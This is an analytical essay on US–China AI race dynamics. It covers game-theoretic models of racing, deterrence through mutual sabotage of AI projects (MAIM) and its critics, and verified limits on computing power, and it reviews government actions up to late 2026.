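*D* does not appear in the formula, because a state loses it whether it leads or follows. Suppose *D* is 1,000, *I* is 10, *π* is 0.5 and the follower gets nothing. A state will then deploy if the prize exceeds 20, but deploying is worth the risk to it only if the prize exceeds 1,020, the same threshold as for a nuclear first strike with these numbers. Between 20 and 1,020, states rush to deploy even though the one that deploys expects a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and a larger *D* widens it.

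Tan sets *S* at about zero on the premise that AGI would let the winner dominate the loser militarily, politically and economically. This premise is doubtful for a nuclear power. If the follower could still retaliate, it would keep its territory and government, and it could probably buy or copy some of the technology. The leader would also gain less, since it would not control the follower.

Making second place better would not by itself solve the problem in Tan's model, though. If the follower got 40 per cent of the prize, states would still deploy once the prize exceeded 100. Tan calculates that, with these numbers, the follower would need 49.5 per cent for states to wait until the prize justified the risk to both. Tan suggests reaching that share through a "windfall clause", a binding agreement to share the profits of AGI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines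 the same idea using Armstrong and colleagues' model.

The result depends even more on the assumption that the risk is the same whichever state deploys than on the value of second place. Tan also considers a state that believes it is more careful than its rival. If the state thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 per cent chance, it will deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. If it instead expects its rival to wait until the chance of safety is 60 per cent, its threshold rises from 20 to 220.

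Other models reach different conclusions from Tan's about whether danger deters racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but don't race at all if it is high. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can agree to hold back before a race begins if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's own model assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate, so it is better evidence about the last months of a race than about whether governments have to start one.

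### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which Amadori and colleagues quote at length. He expects automated AI research to move so fast that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The leader could have AI far beyond human ability while its rival's AI only roughly matched humans. He also expects the resulting military advantage to be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". If he is right on both points, second place is worth almost nothing, and racing is the better choice in the simple model above, almost regardless of the downsides.

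Once the United States is clearly going to win, Aschenbrenner would have it offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would give them a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept limits on the spread of the technology and common safety rules.

Such a deal would make second place much better, but only if the loser could trust it, and a winner able to ignore nuclear deterrents could also break its promises. If China believed the American offer, it would have much less reason to race, as would the United States if it believed a matching Chinese offer. The argument for racing therefore holds only if an American promise would be credible and a Chinese one would not. Many Americans would find that reasonable, but Chinese leaders have no obvious reason to agree.

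### The case that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. They also treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst-case outcome for a state, as bad as human extinction. So they too see second place as worth nothing, but they think first place is worth far less than advocates of racing suppose.

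A state would have to overcome three dangers to benefit from winning the AI race. Its rivals might go to war to stop it. It might lose control of its AI, which is more likely if the AI improves fast enough to give a decisive advantage, because researchers would have little time to develop new methods of control. Finally, whoever controlled the AI would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier and could end the American democracy that the race was meant to protect.

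Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back if the other will. They illustrate it with these payoffs to each state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That threshold depends heavily on the value of 10 for mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to be better than even. Katzke and Futerman are right that restraint could be stable in both cases, but the two sides need to trust each other more when they gain less from it.

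They also describe a case in which a state would race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own AI, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. American leaders will go ahead if they think a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also dispute the value of winning. They begin with payoffs that an advocate of racing might accept: 4 for racing alone, 3 each if neither races, 2 each if both do, and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does. They then reduce the payoff from a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers. For instance, if racing doubles the speed of progress, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces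 it. They also reduce the payoff from racing alone to 3, because coming first might not bring dominance.

These changes weaken the case for racing less than they seem to. A state whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or not, but if the rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing never gives a lower payoff, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that restraint makes the rival less likely to race and that cooperation would bring further benefits. Their argument depends mostly on these two points, and the payoffs include neither.

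The argument would be stronger if the paper also applied its doubts about dominance to the loser. "Deterrence or dominance?" suggests that a decisive advantage might require AI many steps ahead of a rival's, not just one. In that case, a state that held back and came a close second would not lose everything. If its payoff were above 1, rather than 0, it would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

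### How far China trails the United States

In late 2026, the best Chinese AI models that anyone can download are some months behind the strongest American models on sale. The true gap may be larger, because the leading American companies have more powerful models they have not released.

The difference in computing power looks much bigger. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more electricity for the same work. Comparing single sites is a poor way to measure each country's total computing power, but it gives a better indication of who can run the largest training projects in one place.

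A country with such small data centres can be only months behind partly because catching up is easier than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so the leader must spend more on each successive improvement. A follower can also use *distillation*, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. One US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

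Predictions about the gap depend on which explanation is right. If Chinese progress comes mainly from distillation, American companies could widen the gap by keeping their best models to themselves, since a rival cannot train on outputs it never sees. Secrecy would help much less if Chinese researchers' own work accounts for most of the progress.

A follower could also catch up by stealing a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that analysts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that stopping the best-resourced state attackers requires level five. The follower would still need enough chips to run the model widely and improve it. China's shortage of chips may matter more once AI does most of the research, because the number of AI researchers a country can run depends on its computing power.

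### When following closely is safe

A follower's delay can grow even if it never stops working. Suppose it starts six months after the leader and advances at half the leader's speed. It reaches the leader's two-year mark four and a half years after the leader started, so its delay has grown to two and a half years. If it can copy the leader well enough to keep pace, the delay stays at six months.

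Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a disarming strike. A nuclear power that was six months behind, and needed another year to cover roads, deploy decoys and repair its command network, would be ready after 18 months, probably in time. If it were two and a half years behind and could not begin until it had caught up, it would need three and a half years, which might be too late. Following closely protects less against better analysis of existing satellite images, because that requires no construction and six months of automated research might be enough to produce it.

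The follower does not have to match the leader in everything. It can apply a version of minimal deterrence and ask whether its submarines, launchers and command network would survive an attack by the leader's AI. AI that hides weapons competes with AI that finds them, so the AI capability a state needs will keep rising, as China's need for warheads apparently did. But defending an arsenal is a much smaller task than leading the world in AI, and simple measures such as netting do not require advanced AI. A country without nuclear weapons does not have this option and would depend on an ally.

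Close competition also endangers the follower. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows where the others stand, a narrower margin makes the leader take more risks unless second place becomes less bad in at least the same proportion. With a margin of 0.1, the leader's AI has a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster if second place is worthless, but the leader chooses complete safety if second place is worth 0.9. The leader therefore also has to believe that it could survive being overtaken.

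The United States has unusually good reasons to think it could survive coming second in AI. A Chinese lead would threaten its survival only if China could also find and sink American missile submarines at sea, which is probably the hardest part of a disarming strike. China might still gain influence over American allies or a larger share of the world economy. But to justify running a high risk of catastrophe to avoid second place, American leaders would need a reason to think those submarines will soon be vulnerable.

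## Sabotage as a substitute for mutual vulnerability

A state that fears losing the AI race could try to stop the leader from finishing instead of trying to win. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in March 2025, builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility, called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM).

The argument for deterrence by sabotage begins with what a rival would fear. A state that built superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it kept control of it, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Other states would therefore have good reason to disable the project early, and a government that expected them to do so would gain little by trying to build superintelligence. Each state's AI projects would be exposed to sabotage by its rivals, much as each superpower's cities were exposed to the other's missiles.

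Delaney separates two claims that the proposal conflates. The descriptive claim is that states will behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it. The normative claim is that they should make the arrangement more stable, for instance by saying in advance what they would object to and agreeing on an *escalation ladder*, a sequence of responses from covert disruption to military attack.

### How the threat differs from nuclear retaliation

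| | Nuclear deterrence | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | Cities and industry | An AI project, at least to begin with |
| When a state would carry it out | After an attack | Before the rival gains its advantage |
| What would trigger it | Incoming missiles or nuclear explosions | Progress in AI research, which outsiders have to estimate |
| Whether it survives the rival's first move | Yes, if enough weapons survive | Probably not, once the rival has superintelligence |
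| Whether a state can try again | Hardly, since failure means nuclear war | Yes, until the project is out of reach |

Threats of nuclear retaliation and threats of sabotage differ most in their timing. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. A submarine can retaliate after an attack, but sabotage that comes too late accomplishes nothing. Pimpale warns that once the lead is large enough, the leader will already have trained very capable AI systems, so a lagging state has to act early.

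One advantage of sabotage is that a state can try it on a small scale, see how the rival responds, and then do more. But developers can repair the damage and start again. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of superintelligence, David Abecassis reports that the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other in war games he had seen, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

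Under MAIM, a data centre is also both an exposed target, like a city, and a potential weapon. Nuclear strategy keeps these roles separate, and Waltz thought that exposed weapons tempted each side to attack first.

### Whether sabotage would cost enough to deter

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives.

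We can calculate when this objection holds. Suppose a state values a successful project at 100 units more than giving up, and a rival's sabotage would stop the project with probability *m*. Let *x* be what the state would lose to sabotage beyond the project itself, including wasted money and damage from any wider conflict. The state's expected gain from going ahead is 100(1 − *m*) − *mx*, so the threat deters it only if *x* is greater than 100(1 − *m*)/*m*.

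| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Extra loss needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 80% | 25 |
| 95% | About 5 |
| 99% | About 1 |

If sabotage almost always works, the prospect of wasting money may be enough to deter a state from seeking dominance through AI. If it works only half the time, the state's rival must also threaten a further loss as large as the whole prize, which in a contest for world dominance could mean war.

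Abecassis makes the same point using the standard distinction between *deterrence by denial*, which persuades an opponent that an action will fail, and *deterrence by punishment*, which threatens to make the opponent worse off even if the action succeeds. Strategists usually consider denial more stable. MAIM is meant to work by denial, but Abecassis thinks sabotage would only delay a project, which would push states towards punishment.

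Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. If a state reserves its severest responses for the most dangerous methods, the rival may choose safer ones. The rival also has to spend money protecting its project, and if it ignores every warning, other states learn something about its intentions.

Fear of a shared catastrophe does not slow the race in Tan's model, but the threat of sabotage could, because the cost of being sabotaged falls only on the state that goes ahead. With Tan's example numbers, adding an expected sabotage cost of 90 units to the deployment cost of 10 raises the prize needed to justify deploying from 20 units to 200.

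Schelling's condition that a victim must be able to avoid punishment by complying also applies to threats of sabotage. A state that stops its project while the rival continues may end up at the rival's mercy, so it has little reason to stop. The threat would work better if the state making it also promised to hold back its own project. Delaney thinks China might make such a promise, since a government worried enough to attack American AI projects would probably also accept limits on its own.

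### Unclear triggers and false alarms

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line is an *intelligence recursion*, meaning fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this line comes too late, because a rival might have very little time to respond once a state crossed it. A state could also approach it gradually, with no single step large enough to justify an attack.

Events since then support the second objection, because AI took over most of the coding at the leading laboratories gradually. A demand to stop partway through would also be an attempt to halt something already under way. Schelling calls this compellence, and it is harder than deterrence.

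Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by shutting down the American power grid. But shutting down another country's grid is plainly hostile, whereas training AI models is ordinary business, so a company could cross a vague line without meaning to threaten anybody.

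A state would also have to judge how close its rival was to dominance, which is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold distinguishes false negatives, which let a rival gain dominance unnoticed, from false positives, which lead a state to sabotage something harmless, such as a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud computing service.

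False positives could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that in any year there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. If the rival is close, the intelligence agency detects it 90 per cent of the time. If the rival is not close, the agency wrongly raises the alarm 5 per cent of the time. Only about 27 per cent of its alarms would then be correct. If the chance that the rival is close were 20 per cent, about 82 per cent of the alarms would be correct. A government's response to the same evidence therefore depends heavily on how likely it already thought it was that the rival was close.

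Spying to reduce this uncertainty can make matters worse, because an agent who copies a laboratory's files to measure its progress also steals its methods. Arnold describes a spiral in which each state expects an attack as soon as it seems close to success, so it considers attacking first. The RAND critics warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Abecassis adds that the proposal is partly circular, because its supporters want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state may need inspections to know when the threat is justified.

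Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. This is a fair defence of the descriptive claim but a weaker one of the normative claim, because a government that has come to see sabotage as legitimate self-defence is probably more likely to act on a false alarm.

### Sabotaging a nuclear power

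Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and conclude that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a visible trigger, clear responsibility for an attack, and a shared understanding of the rules. The other three are uncertain: whether a state's ability to respond would survive a first move, whether its response would work, and whether it could keep control of advanced AI.

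Hendrycks and Khoja consider several of these comparisons irrelevant because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. They add that the risk of sabotage can discourage a state even if it never learns who was responsible. That is true if the state is discouraged simply because it expects its projects to fail. But an anonymous attack cannot communicate a demand, and the victim might mistake it for an accident.

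Nuclear deterrence may also protect the data centres. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. An open attack on American soil would be far more provocative than a cyberattack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat to attack them is not credible.

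Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI projects depend on a few very large sites and fragile supply chains, and that states could disrupt these for months or years. The two sides are partly describing different aims, and delaying one project is much easier than destroying a national industry. A delay might be enough for an attacker that used the time to catch up or to protect its nuclear forces.

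If neither side backed down, the dispute would become a contest in risk-taking, which Waltz would expect the side with more at stake to win. A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent within two years might think it had more at stake than the owner of the data centre. But the owner might also see the project as vital, so each side could reasonably expect the other to give way.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more favourable to the idea, because sabotage on both sides would slow the race. They still see a danger if projects become so well protected that covert methods stop working, leaving only the threat of military attack.

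### Delaney's estimate

Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China might intervene, and breaks the argument into three premises:

1. China expects to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If both hold, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

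Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent, for the descriptive claim.

Delaney justifies multiplying the probabilities by calling the premises "largely independent". Multiplication does not require independence if each figure is conditional on the premises before it, as the wording implies, but it is unclear whether the figures really are conditional. Delaney also says that China is less likely to act if it expects a strong American response, so the second and third premises both depend on American resolve.

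Suppose the United States is equally likely to be yielding or defiant, and China can tell which. If the United States is yielding, China acts 80 per cent of the time, and the United States then backs down 90 per cent of the time. If it is defiant, China acts 40 per cent of the time, and the United States then backs down 30 per cent of the time. Each premise still averages 60 per cent across the two cases, but both hold 42 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent if they were independent. This raises the overall estimate to about 29 per cent.

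The link could also work the other way if an attack made Americans angrier and less willing to compromise. If both premises average 60 per cent and nothing is known about how they are related, the overall figure could be anywhere from 14 to 42 per cent.

A more important problem is that Delaney misdescribes the 25 per cent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. The second premise already includes a six-month delay, so on these figures the chance of such a delay is at least 42 per cent, whether or not the United States backs down. The second premise also requires China to act, so the calculation leaves out cases in which the threat alone persuades the United States not to race, where deterrence would have worked perfectly. The 25 per cent is therefore best read as the chance that China attacks and the United States then gives in.

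### Resilience and verified limits

Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, prefers that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also recommends good intelligence on rivals, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and protecting AI systems and society against attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise recommend resilience and countermeasures, without trying to win or slow the race.

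Mazarr's case depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one side complete control. If progress were sudden, states would be most tempted to break a promise not to attack exactly when it mattered. Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, under which states should not protect their projects so heavily that rivals can no longer disrupt them.

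Verified limits would address the fear itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a small, tamper-resistant processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for. In a stricter version, the processor would refuse computations that broke agreed rules, and no single government could change those rules. They describe two kinds of guarantee:

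- *Balance-of-power guarantees* stop any state from getting too far ahead. They could cap the computing power used to train a model or the total capacity of data centres, require states to share leading models, or let each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing. Aarne and Petrie regard that mutual veto as a less explosive version of MAIM.
- *Sovereignty guarantees* let the leader keep its lead but forbid it to threaten others' security, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

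A sovereignty guarantee covering missile defence would have a precedent in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Such a guarantee would be weaker against technology that nobody has foreseen. Ruling out an unknown way of finding submarines, for example, would mean monitoring a country's whole research system. Aarne and Petrie think this might eventually be possible if AI systems running on guaranteed chips did most of the research, but they call it intrusive and very challenging.

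If inspectors thoroughly tested one in every thousand AI chips at random, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one tampered chip if there were 1,000 of them, and a 99 per cent chance if there were 5,000. The method therefore works best against large secret projects. It would do little against theft, since a thief might need only one compromised chip to extract a powerful model.

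Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why nuclear treaties were easier to verify than AI agreements would be. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside, but only the SS-20 was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument can measure an AI system's capabilities. Chips can be counted and electricity use can be measured, so limits on computing power are much closer to nuclear arms control than limits on capabilities are.

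Even if a treaty could be verified, both sides would have to agree to it. Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap satellite constellations, interceptors, or the computing power used for military research, but argues that the leading side has no incentive to join if only the lagging side would benefit. He thinks past arms control treaties worked only when they burdened both sides about equally.

The objection is strong when the leader is sure of its lead and of its control over its own AI. A leader without that confidence would gain from a treaty. A limit on computing power would lower the risk of losing control, and a reassured rival would be less likely to sabotage projects or put its missiles on hair-trigger alert. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja would add that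 the threat of sabotage gives the leader a reason to negotiate, so deterrence could lead to verified limits.

Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer sovereignty guarantees, and lagging states to press for balance-of-power guarantees while they still have military and economic leverage. As the gap grows, the leader has less to gain from signing and the lagging state has less to offer. An agreement is therefore most likely while the two are close, though each may still hope to win at that point.

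### What governments had done by late 2026

The clearest step came at a Washington summit in September 2026. The White House said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

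These measures could prevent a misunderstanding, a goal that supporters and critics of MAIM share. But a channel and a dialogue do not cap computing power or allow inspections. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the summit as short on breakthroughs and noted that the leaders differed in tone. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

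American export controls on advanced chips come closer to the theory, because they deliberately slow a rival's AI development. However, the leader imposes them on the follower, whereas MAIM is mainly about the follower threatening the leader. They also work mostly by denying China equipment, whatever China decides to do, so in Schelling's terms they are closer to brute force than to a threat.

China's known responses have been to build its own chips and, according to American agencies, to copy American models through distillation. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that stealing a model is itself a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals. If so, MAIM already has some support. But copying gives the follower a reason to let the leader continue, since it could not copy from a project it had disabled.

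Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither government seemed to be thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

Chinese and American nuclear policies follow an older pattern. Pimpale's simplest advice to a state worried about its deterrent is to build more nuclear weapons, as China is doing. The United States is pursuing Golden Dome, a missile defence system of the kind that a sovereignty guarantee would restrict.
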